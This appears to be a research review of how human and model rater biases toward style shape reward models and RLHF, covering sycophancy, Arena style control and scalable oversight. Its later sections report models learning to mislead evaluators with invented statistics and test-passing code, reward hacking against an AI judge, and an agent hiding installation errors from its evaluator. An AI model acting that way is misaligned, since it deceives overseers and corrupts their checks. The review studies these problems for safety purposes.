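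Participants in the multiple-choice experiments knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. People seem to do better when they have some knowledge of the subject. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 pieces of chatbot advice on common health problems such as heartburn and a child's fever. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate piece of advice was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate piece was accurate. Inaccuracy lowered trust by about two points on a seven-point scale, while whether the tone was confident or tentative made little difference.

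This is evidence against the idea that style generally overwhelms accuracy, but it is weak evidence about tone in particular. Participants found the chatbot confident even when it was supposed to sound tentative. Denecke and Gabarron also didn't vary tone independently of accuracy, and they decided for themselves which advice was accurate, without a clinician. The results for individual problems suggest that style may mislead people more easily when they know less about the subject. Only 11% accepted the wrong advice about heartburn, which many people have had, while 36% accepted the wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision.

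### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

Approval and accuracy can also diverge when an assistant disagrees with its users. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy above agreement. Two sycophantic versions were instructed to flatter users and agree with them, one mildly and the other strongly. The fourth had no special instructions.

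All four versions were about equally accurate on ordinary knowledge questions, at 53% to 54%, but they differed when a user kept arguing for a wrong answer. After several rounds, the objective version was still right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Its trust rating averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary version, perhaps because that version was already quite agreeable.

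None of this shows that people overlooked errors. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on test questions, but they measured approval in conversations about policy, where there was often no correct answer. People changed their ratings of the policies in 36% to 39% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions, but changing an opinion about the working week isn't the same as correcting a false belief. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

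The objective version differed in tone, but it also disagreed more, and people may dislike disagreement from anyone. The study had no human adviser giving the same replies, so it can't show whether people held the assistant to a standard they reserve for machines. Still, if people trusted an AI more for behaving like an impartial machine, the objective version should have had an advantage, and it came last.

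### The same message in two styles

A more direct test is to keep the message the same and make it sound more or less like a machine. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), another study from November, did this with speech. Each of 81 participants read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms and picked one of three diagnoses. An AI voice then either confirmed the choice or recommended another diagnosis, and the participant chose again. The voice was expressive, with audible breaths and hesitations, for half of the cases and flat and mechanical for the other half, but the verbal content of each recommendation was the same.

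Participants revised their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. The voice made no significant difference to how often they revised. In the researchers' fitted model, a typical participant would switch after a contradiction about 42% of the time with the mechanical voice and 45% with the expressive one. Participants rated the expressive voice as more trustworthy and the two as equally competent. If people trusted an AI more for sounding like one, the mechanical voice should have been more persuasive.

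The experiment measured whether people changed their minds, but not whether they gave up a wrong belief for a right one. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues wrote the cases without medical training and did not treat any diagnosis as correct. An AI that can persuade people to change nearly half their choices could correct many errors or introduce many. Both voices were synthetic, and participants found both fairly artificial, so a real human voice might have had a different effect. The result also may not carry over to the wording and layout of written answers, because a voice can sound mechanical while reading a chatty sentence.

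An experiment with written answers supports the same conclusion. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues, including the creators of the HumT score, gave each of 804 people one of four stories about a personal conflict. Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong in all four. Participants imagined themselves as the narrator and read an AI's verdict, which either agreed with the Reddit users or took the narrator's side. Each verdict had two versions, one in the AI's usual style and one in a warm, casual style, like a message from a close friend.

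When the AI took the narrator's side, participants rated the narrator's behaviour about two points higher on a seven-point scale from wrong to right. The style of the message did not affect this judgement, so a machine-like style made people no more likely to accept a verdict that most Reddit readers would have called mistaken. Style did have modest effects on whether participants saw the AI as moral and whether they would use it again, but these depended on which side the AI took.

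A popular verdict on Reddit is a weaker standard of correctness than a fact, and participants read one message rather than choosing between two. As in the voice experiment, the speaker was always an AI. But a stereotype-match effect is supposed to appear when people know they are dealing with an AI, as they did in both experiments. If the effect were large, at least one experiment should have shown some sign of it.

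Adding a human source is not difficult. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received diagnostic advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. They rated the advice higher when the label named an AI. All of the advice was correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether the label made errors harder to spot. It also didn't vary how machine-like the wording was. The same design could test the stereotype-match effect if some of the advice were wrong and each piece were written in both a machine-like and a plain style. If the effect exists, physicians would miss more errors in the machine-like version than in the plain one, and the gap would be larger when the label named an AI than when it named a radiologist.

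### Whether style is a fair clue

One defense of raters is that judging by style is reasonable when they can't check an answer. If careful writers are usually right, careful writing is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose raters see many pairs of answers, each with one right answer and one wrong one, and only one of the two is a list. If the list is right in 70% of pairs, a rater who knows nothing about the subject and always picks the list will be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

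The error rates that Hosking and colleagues collected allow a rough test of this defence. In their benchmark, authoritative answers had at least as many errors as hesitant ones, so assertiveness was a poor clue. Complex answers had fewer factual errors than simple ones, but crowdworkers reported almost the same rate for both. The benchmark is too small to be sure of either difference, but it suggests that the crowdworkers relied on assertiveness when complexity might have been a better clue.

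In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied length without regard to whether the answer was right, so length could not have helped participants judge correctness. The experiment is a good test of whether length sways people, but it gives little evidence about whether they are foolish to let it, because in ordinary life someone who can explain an answer at length may well be more likely to know it.

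The same experiment shows that wording can help people judge whether an answer is right if it reflects how confident the model is. Besides length, the researchers varied the explanation's opening words ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure"), and people's confidence rose and fell accordingly. The researchers then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" went with low-probability answers. In those cases people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they had been with ordinary explanations. This didn't help them answer the questions themselves, since they had no better answer to give. A rater comparing two answers might benefit more, because they only need to judge which is less reliable.

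This is the strongest support for the defence, but it applies to honest expressions of confidence, not to style in general. It also depends on raters accepting an honest "I am not sure", and the low scores for hesitant answers suggest they often won't.

A clue that is usually right still distorts preference data. In the example with the lists, raters who always choose the list also choose it in the 30% of comparisons where it is wrong. A reward model would learn that lists are always better, although they were better in 70% of the comparisons.

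For tone to help raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, it also has to track accuracy between those answers, which is a stricter requirement than tracking it across prompts. A chatbot might sound confident on easy questions and hesitant on hard ones, so its tone would help show which questions it can answer. But if it answers one hard question twice, the two answers may differ in tone only because its wording varies by chance. In that case, the more confident answer is no more likely to be correct, and a rater who picks it for its tone is relying on a pattern that holds only across questions.

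## How a small rater bias grows in the reward model and in training

A rater who picks the more confident of two answers affects only one comparison. The reward model turns thousands of such choices into a scoring rule, and training then applies that rule to everything the language model writes. A slight preference among raters can make a chatbot use a style far more often. But raters don't cause all of this increase, because reward models also learn to give higher scores to features that people don't prefer.

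### What the reward model learns

Putting the rater's implicit score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \sigma(a\,\Delta c + b\,\Delta z), \qquad b = g + m\,e$$

Here $\Delta c$ is 1 if only answer 1 is correct, −1 if only answer 2 is, and 0 if there is no difference. $\Delta z$ works the same way for machine-like style. $a$ is the weight of correctness, and $b$ is the total weight of style, which combines the general style bias $g$ with the stereotype-match effect $m$ and the rater's expectation $e$. The source-label effect cancels out.

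Some raters give correctness a weight of 1.0 and style a weight of 1.4. When both answers are right and one is a list, they choose the list 80% of the time. When both are in plain words and one is right, they choose the right one 73% of the time. The reward model's penalty is lowest when its predictions match these rates, which requires a score difference of $\log(0.80/0.20) \approx 1.4$ in the first kind of pair and $\log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1.0$ in the second. It therefore learns both weights, and given enough comparisons, it would learn even a style weight as small as 0.1. However, it can't learn why raters like the style, because preference data don't record what they expected.

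This assumes that the reward model can recognise a correct answer. Suppose instead that it recognises lists but not errors, and that the raters care about correctness ($a = 1$) but not about style ($b = 0$). If the list is right in 80% of the pairs with one list and one right answer, the raters will choose the list 64% of the time, because they tend to choose right answers. The reward model fits these choices best by adding 0.57 to the reward for lists, so it learns a style bias that the raters don't have.

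### How training magnifies a score difference

The next step is to train the language model against these scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that the model $\pi$ writes to prompts $x$. The second is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those the starting model writes. It also keeps the language model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

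To find the best trade-off, imagine moving a little probability from answer 2 to answer 1. The average score rises in proportion to $r_1 - r_2$. The penalty rises in proportion to $\beta$ times the difference between $\log(\pi_1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref},1})$ and $\log(\pi_2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref},2})$. At the optimum the two are equal for every pair of answers, which gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

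Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then divides by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. $Z(x)$ cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so training multiplies the odds of answer 1 against answer 2 by $\exp((r_1 - r_2)/\beta)$.

In Juzek and Ward's larger experiment, raters chose the text with more overused words 52.4% of the time. This corresponds to a score difference of $\log(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers have the favoured style and are otherwise no better or worse than the rest.

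| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds grow | Share of answers in the favoured style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 22.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 43% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 93% |

With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the model's odds of using the style by 1.10, which is also the raters' odds of choosing it (52.4 to 47.6). Lowering the penalty to $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the model's odds by $1.10^{10}$, or about 2.6, so the raters' slight preference has a much larger effect.

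The penalty strengths in the table and the single style marker are illustrative. Real answers differ in many ways at once, and developers may stop training well before the optimum. The scale of the scores also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

Training amplifies uncertainty about the bias in the same way. The 95% confidence interval for Juzek and Ward's result is roughly 49% to 55%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a true rate of 49% would reduce the style's share from 10% to 7%, while a rate of 55% would raise it to 45%. Because the experiment can't distinguish between these rates, it is of little use for predicting the effect of training.

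Training also magnifies the weight of correctness, which can limit the damage. Two sets of raters could produce the same 60–40 vote for the wrong battery list with different weights. The first set gives correctness a weight of 1.0 and style 1.4, while the second gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a right list, a wrong list, a right plain answer or a wrong plain answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, nearly all answers are lists in both cases. With the first set of raters, wrong lists almost disappear, because right lists score 1.0 more. With the second set, right lists score only 0.2 more, and wrong lists still make up 12% of answers.

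That calculation assumes that the language model can write a right list and that the reward model can recognise one. If the only choices are the wrong list and the right plain answer, and the list starts at 10% of answers, its reward lead of 0.4 means that training raises its share to about 86%.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model but has the same optimum as training with one, so a 52.4% preference grows by the same factor.

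### Repeated rounds of training

Developers can also train in rounds. In each round, the current model writes new pairs of answers, a reward model or the language model itself picks the winners, and the model trains on those picks. If each round penalises drift only from the previous round's model, each round multiplies the odds of the favoured style again. Two rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ take the style from 10% to 43%, the same as one round with $\beta = 0.05$, and a third takes it to about 66%.

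Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found such a drift in practice in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model and 10,000 comparisons, and had four more sets of 5,000 prompts for later rounds. GPT-4o inferred which features, such as clarity, format or tone, had decided each preference. With two existing training methods, the mix of features moved further from the original over successive rounds. The initial comparisons came from UltraFeedback, where an AI supplied the preferences, so the experiment shows how bias accumulates but not how much of it comes from people.

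Their remedy is to work out the original mix of preferred features, assign features to new prompts in the same proportions, and tell the model to write accordingly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares models' answers, this raised the length-adjusted win rate by 7.66 percentage points over the model before preference training, 2.11 points more than an existing method did. The method prevents bias from growing, but it doesn't remove any bias that the first comparisons contained.

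There could be a second feedback loop through the public. If chatbots write more lists, people may come to expect lists from a chatbot. That would raise $e$ and, if $m$ is positive, give style more weight in the next round of preference data. None of these studies tests this, and the effect could also be the opposite, since "delve" seemed to count against a text once readers recognised it as typical of ChatGPT.

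### Reward models that like what people dislike

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models share people's preferences by giving both the same matched rewrites, pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the first four features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions required technical knowledge. All four reward models were trained on the same public dataset, Skywork.

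The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. Averaged over the five exaggerated features, people tended slightly to choose the answer with less of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to choose the answer with more of it (+0.36).

Structure was the exception, because the reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and people did so about as often. This is good evidence that people like lists even when the content is nearly the same, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would like lists as much from a human writer.

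A high percentage here may reflect a small but consistent difference in scores, because a reward model always picks the answer with the higher score. If it scored every list just 0.1 higher than the alternative, it would choose the list every time, although the formula would translate that lead into a 52.5% chance of winning. This can't explain the results for length or jargon, however. Picking the higher score exaggerates a preference in its existing direction, so a model that matched people's preference against long answers should have chosen them less than 33.7% of the time.

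On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That is a high rate, but the human verdicts were noisy too. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement among the human raters on an index that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. It averaged 0.72 for length and 0.74 for sycophancy, while three people choosing between two answers at random would average 0.75. For those features, no reward model could have matched the majority reliably. The overall rates are more trustworthy because noise in single verdicts largely averages out.

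Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose chatbots as judges. The chatbots chose the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The four reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

### How many of the labels come from people

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced these biases to the training data, where answers in list form had won 65.5% of their comparisons with answers in other forms. Jargon had a smaller advantage: when only one answer used it, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Human annotators did not choose the winners in most of the dataset, although the researchers describe them as human choices.

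Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, who built the dataset, list where its 81,973 labels came from:

| Source of the label | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

The version that Bharadwaj and colleagues used leaves out about 5,000 of the comparisons that ArmoRM labelled, which raises the human share only to 18%. Nearly half of the human labels concern safety. In those comparisons, a refusal beats a helpful answer if the request is harmful and loses if it is harmless, so a rule determines the label, not anyone's taste in writing. Human ratings of helpfulness decided only 7,221 comparisons, or about 9% of the total.

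The 65.5% figure therefore mainly reflects which answers ArmoRM scores higher. The same is true of the training figure for jargon, which may explain why jargon-heavy answers won slightly more than half of the training comparisons but only a fifth of the votes in the matched pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest instead that people notice a feature more when little else differs, and both explanations could be true.

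ArmoRM's labeling method could also strengthen a bias. It scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer became the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser. If the five were equally good but ArmoRM scored lists 0.1 higher, a list would win whenever there was one. The next reward model would then learn from data in which lists always beat plain answers, even though the original human raters might have preferred lists only 52.5% of the time.

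ArmoRM also often rated answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones. Liu and colleagues noticed this, attributed it to a bias in the reward model, and subtracted 0.05 or 0.1 from some of the scores by hand.

Some of what looks like rater bias therefore arises in the models. A researcher who finds that a chatbot overuses jargon can't infer that raters like jargon, since it could have spread from one reward model to the next against people's wishes. But people in the matched comparisons did like lists.

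### Hedged answers and recognisable writers

In an older study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, scored expressions of confidence and doubt. The model scored replies to questions about capital cities, each consisting only of an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

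In the datasets behind the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. If that means a split of about 54.5 to 45.5, the equivalent score difference is 0.18. The reward model's difference was 5.89, which would give the plain opening a 99.7% chance of being chosen.

The comparison is rough, because the raters judged whole answers and the reward model scored fragments that named no city. A reward model can behave strangely on text unlike its training data. Still, the reward model severely penalized something that people only mildly disliked. Emphatic openings also scored far below plain ones, so the reward model did not simply reward confidence.

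Zhou and colleagues found that the versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while the versions without RLHF used more hedges. This fits the idea that training magnified the penalty, though the versions also differed in other ways. The models were from 2023, and current chatbots may handle doubt differently.

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which people watch a video and choose the more accurate of two AI descriptions of the emotions in it. The two descriptions always came from different models in a set of seven. The researchers asked how well they could predict people's choices without seeing the video or reading the descriptions.

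A simple regression that used only the length of each description and which model wrote it scored 65.8, on a scale where guessing scores about 50 and 100 is perfect. AI judges trained on the same choices scored 66.5 when given the descriptions and 66.8 when also given the video's pictures and sound. The judges weren't told which model wrote each description, but the models' styles were so distinct that a basic word-counting program could identify the writer 99.5% of the time.

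Some models won 79% of their comparisons and others 32%, but the winners may well have described the emotions better, so this doesn't show that people chose by style. The trained judges, however, seem to have learned which model usually wins, much as the reward model in the earlier example learned that lists are usually right. In 552 of the 1,625 pairs, the person had preferred the description from the model with the weaker record, perhaps because it was more accurate that time. The judges still chose the model with the stronger record in 63% to 80% of those pairs.

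A judge with no training on these choices did much the same, favoring the stronger record 64% of the time, so its preference must have come from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues studied one benchmark, with a single annotator for each pair, so the exact figures may not hold for ordinary chatbot answers. But anyone with preference data from named models could repeat their test with few resources.

### Training against a style

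One remedy is to give the reward model examples in which answers in that style lose. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither answer had the feature they wanted to correct. GPT-4o rewrote the losing answer to add the feature, for instance by filling it with jargon, and the reward model was then trained to prefer the original winner to this version. Between 500 and 1,000 of these "counterfactual pairs" per feature were enough to change the models noticeably.

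Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though the results differed widely between features. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
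| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance, and the researchers who designed the method judged vagueness themselves. The method may have made structure and sycophancy slightly worse.

In every counterfactual pair, the answer with the feature loses, so training lowers the style weight $b$ in the formula whether or not people like the style. This helps with jargon, which the reward models overvalued relative to people, but does harm with lists, where the model's weight was already about right. To use the method, developers need to know in advance which preferences are mistaken, and this requires human judgements of matched pairs. They could instead train on those judgements directly and let people decide how much a list is worth.

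RewardBench is also an indirect test, since it measures how well the reward model chooses between existing answers. It can't show whether a language model trained with the corrected scores would use less jargon or replace it with another habit that the reward model scores highly.

### Style control in public rankings

Chatbot Arena faces a related problem, because its ranking could reward chatbots for attractive formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organisation that ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

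$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots. The $z$ terms are the differences between their answers in length, lists, headers and bold text, and the $\gamma$ terms are the weights on those differences. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates strengths and weights together, and the site then ranks chatbots by strength alone. Each difference is measured relative to the two answers' total, so the difference between 40 and 20 words counts for much more than the difference between 520 and 500.

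Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight of lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent advantage of lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contained them. Movva and colleagues found a large advantage for formatting in Arena even at equal length, but they combined several kinds of formatting and did not adjust for which chatbot wrote the answer.

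The correction lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

In 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method used by the site, now called Arena, by adding emojis and emotional tone to the list of style features. In August 2025, Arena returned its web search ranking to the ordinary formula because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. A correction fitted to one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another. Outsiders can check how the rankings work because the code is public, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

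In May 2026, Arena added two more corrections to several rankings, after it began to interrupt some one-to-one chats with a comparison between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. The second bias could come from matching expectations, if people liked an answer that sounded like the chatbot they had just been talking to. But they may have been talking to that company's chatbot because they already preferred its answers, or a related model may have been better at continuing the conversation.

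Style control changes the ranking but not the votes, so a company that trains on raw votes from such a site still trains on the voters' preference for long answers.

### What is lost when style carries real quality

Removing the influence of style is harmless only if style is unrelated to quality. LMSYS acknowledged that the two may be related, because a chatbot that explains its reasoning step by step may be more accurate and will also give longer answers. If so, adjusting for length takes away some of the credit it deserves. Arena makes the same point about emotional tone, since cheerful answers may also be better.

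Yang and colleagues tried a stricter version of the idea. They gave their judge separate scores for length, for the writer's usual record and for everything else, and forced the last score to be unrelated to the other two. A text-only judge fell to 50.5, about the level of guessing, when it used only that last score. The judge may never have learned anything beyond style and reputation. But Yang and colleagues point out that the method may also have discarded real differences in quality that were associated with style.

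In the earlier example, where the list is right in 80% of pairs, a judge that can't check facts gets 80% right by choosing lists. If it can no longer respond to lists, it drops to 50%, so the correction makes this judge worse at choosing between existing answers.

A clue that helps a judge rank finished answers can still be a bad thing to train on, because training leads the language model to produce more of whatever the judge rewards. Lists were a sign of accuracy only because the better answers happened to be lists. Once lists earn a higher score, training pushes the language model to write them even when it can't answer correctly, so they no longer indicate accuracy.

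For the same reason, it may be better to improve how well the reward model measures correctness than to suppress its response to style. If it can detect errors, for example by running code or checking a source, it no longer has to rely on lists as a proxy for correctness. Any remaining weight on style would then come from what raters like about lists themselves. Some of that weight is worth keeping, since numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow.

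## Judging answers that the evaluator cannot check

A reward model that can't detect errors relies on style instead, and a person who can't detect them may do the same. Developers want people to supervise AI on work they can't check unaided, such as a long computer program or a claim from an unfamiliar science, and researchers call methods for doing this scalable oversight. The harder an answer is to check, the less evidence the evaluator has to correct an impression based on how it sounds.

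### How a false clue raises confidence

Bayes' rule describes how a clue should change someone's confidence. In terms of odds, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{style})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{style})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{style}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{style}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often correct and wrong answers have the style. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are correct, so the odds that an answer is correct are 7 to 3. A rater who believes that machine-like style is three times as common in correct answers as in wrong ones multiplies those odds by 3 when an answer has the style. The odds become 7 to 1, so the rater is 87.5% confident that the answer is correct. If the style is actually equally common in correct and wrong answers, the true ratio is 1, and only 70% of machine-like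 answers are correct.

Evidence from checking is another factor in the same multiplication. Suppose the rater looks the answer up and finds evidence that is 100 times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. The rater's confidence that the answer is right falls to 2.3%, or 6.5% if it has the favoured style, and the rater rejects it either way. But if the rater has only a vague doubt, which is four times as likely if the answer is wrong, confidence is 37% without the style and 64% with it. The rater's belief about style is equally strong in both cases, but it changes the verdict only when the evidence against the answer is weak.

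The belief may once have been true. If 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones used to sound machine-like, the ratio really was 3, and 87.5% of machine-like answers were correct. Suppose training then makes every answer sound machine-like. The ratio falls to 1, and if the chatbot has become no more accurate, only 70% of its machine-like answers are now correct, but a rater who learned the clue from the older chatbot will still be 87.5% confident in each one.

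When an evaluator compares two answers that both have the style, this mistake doesn't affect which one wins. It does more harm when a supervisor has to accept or reject a single answer.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to catch. They used two small language models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

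Thirty-five evaluators hired through a freelance site had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged model output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on human evaluations of similar arguments and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

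| Task and basis of the reward | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar evaluations | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the output was correct. In the first row, evaluators' judgments after RLHF were less accurate than a coin toss. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they weren't trying less hard.

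The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. These ways of faking evidence would probably work for a human advocate too. Wen and colleagues attributed no answers to a person, so their results don't show a stereotype-match effect, but they do show that training can teach models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses without anyone intending it. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

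These models are old and small, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. But Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw a similar pattern with a newer model and an AI judge. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

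### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Evaluators may also see only part of what an AI did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this mathematically. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. If an installation fails, the agent can let the error message appear or hide it. When the log contains no message, the evaluator doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. The evaluator's score for a log $o$ is an average over what might have happened:

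$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible course of events, $G(s)$ is its true value to the evaluator, and $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability the evaluator gives it after seeing the log. In an invented example, a visible failure is worth −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure scores an empty log at −0.5, so the AI scores higher by hiding the error than by showing it. If the evaluator puts the chance at 90%, the empty log scores −4.5, which is worse than the −4 for a visible failure.

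Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, because the AI gets a higher score by making the evaluator overestimate it more. Suspicion can cause the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent produces a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator takes silence to mean the agent skipped the installation, RLHF teaches the agent to write the report anyway.

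They prove that at least one of these problems must occur under certain conditions, including that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness. The proof compares an AI that gets the evaluator's highest score but isn't truly the best with one that is truly the best but scores lower.

Raters' beliefs about how machines talk could cause two problems. A rater who thinks an impersonal list reflects careful calculation will rate a wrong list too highly. A rater who thinks a short, plain answer means the chatbot did no work will teach it to add unnecessary steps.

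People rarely assign probabilities to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe the AI's behaviour by a few features, such as whether some code is valid or has a security flaw:

$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i, \qquad \text{feedback} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

$\lambda_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is really present, $\epsilon_i$ is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and $R_i$ is how much the evaluator values it. The belief can be wrong even when the evaluator sees everything, as when someone reads a mathematical proof they aren't competent to check.

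A false belief about machine speech belongs in $\epsilon$, not in $R$. Suppose a rater still believes the old figures, that 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones are machine-like. This rater is 87.5% confident in a machine-like answer and 53.8% confident in any other. If correctness is worth 1.0 to the rater and style is worth nothing, the scores differ by 0.337. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the machine-like answer a 58% chance of winning, even if both answers are equally likely to be correct. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to reward the style, although the rater only wants the right answer.

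Developers may want to give lists to people who like them, but not to people who mistake them for a sign of accuracy. If developers knew that a rater chose an answer because its list made it seem accurate, they could treat the choice as a preference for correctness and train for that instead of for lists. The rater's belief about lists would count as a stereotype-match effect only if the rater applied it more to machines than to people.

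Finding out what raters believe is the hard part. In a small demonstration, Lang and colleagues simulated an evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four settings. A version that took the beliefs into account found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth setting, the evaluator's choices fitted more than one set of values, so knowing the beliefs exactly wasn't enough to identify the right set.

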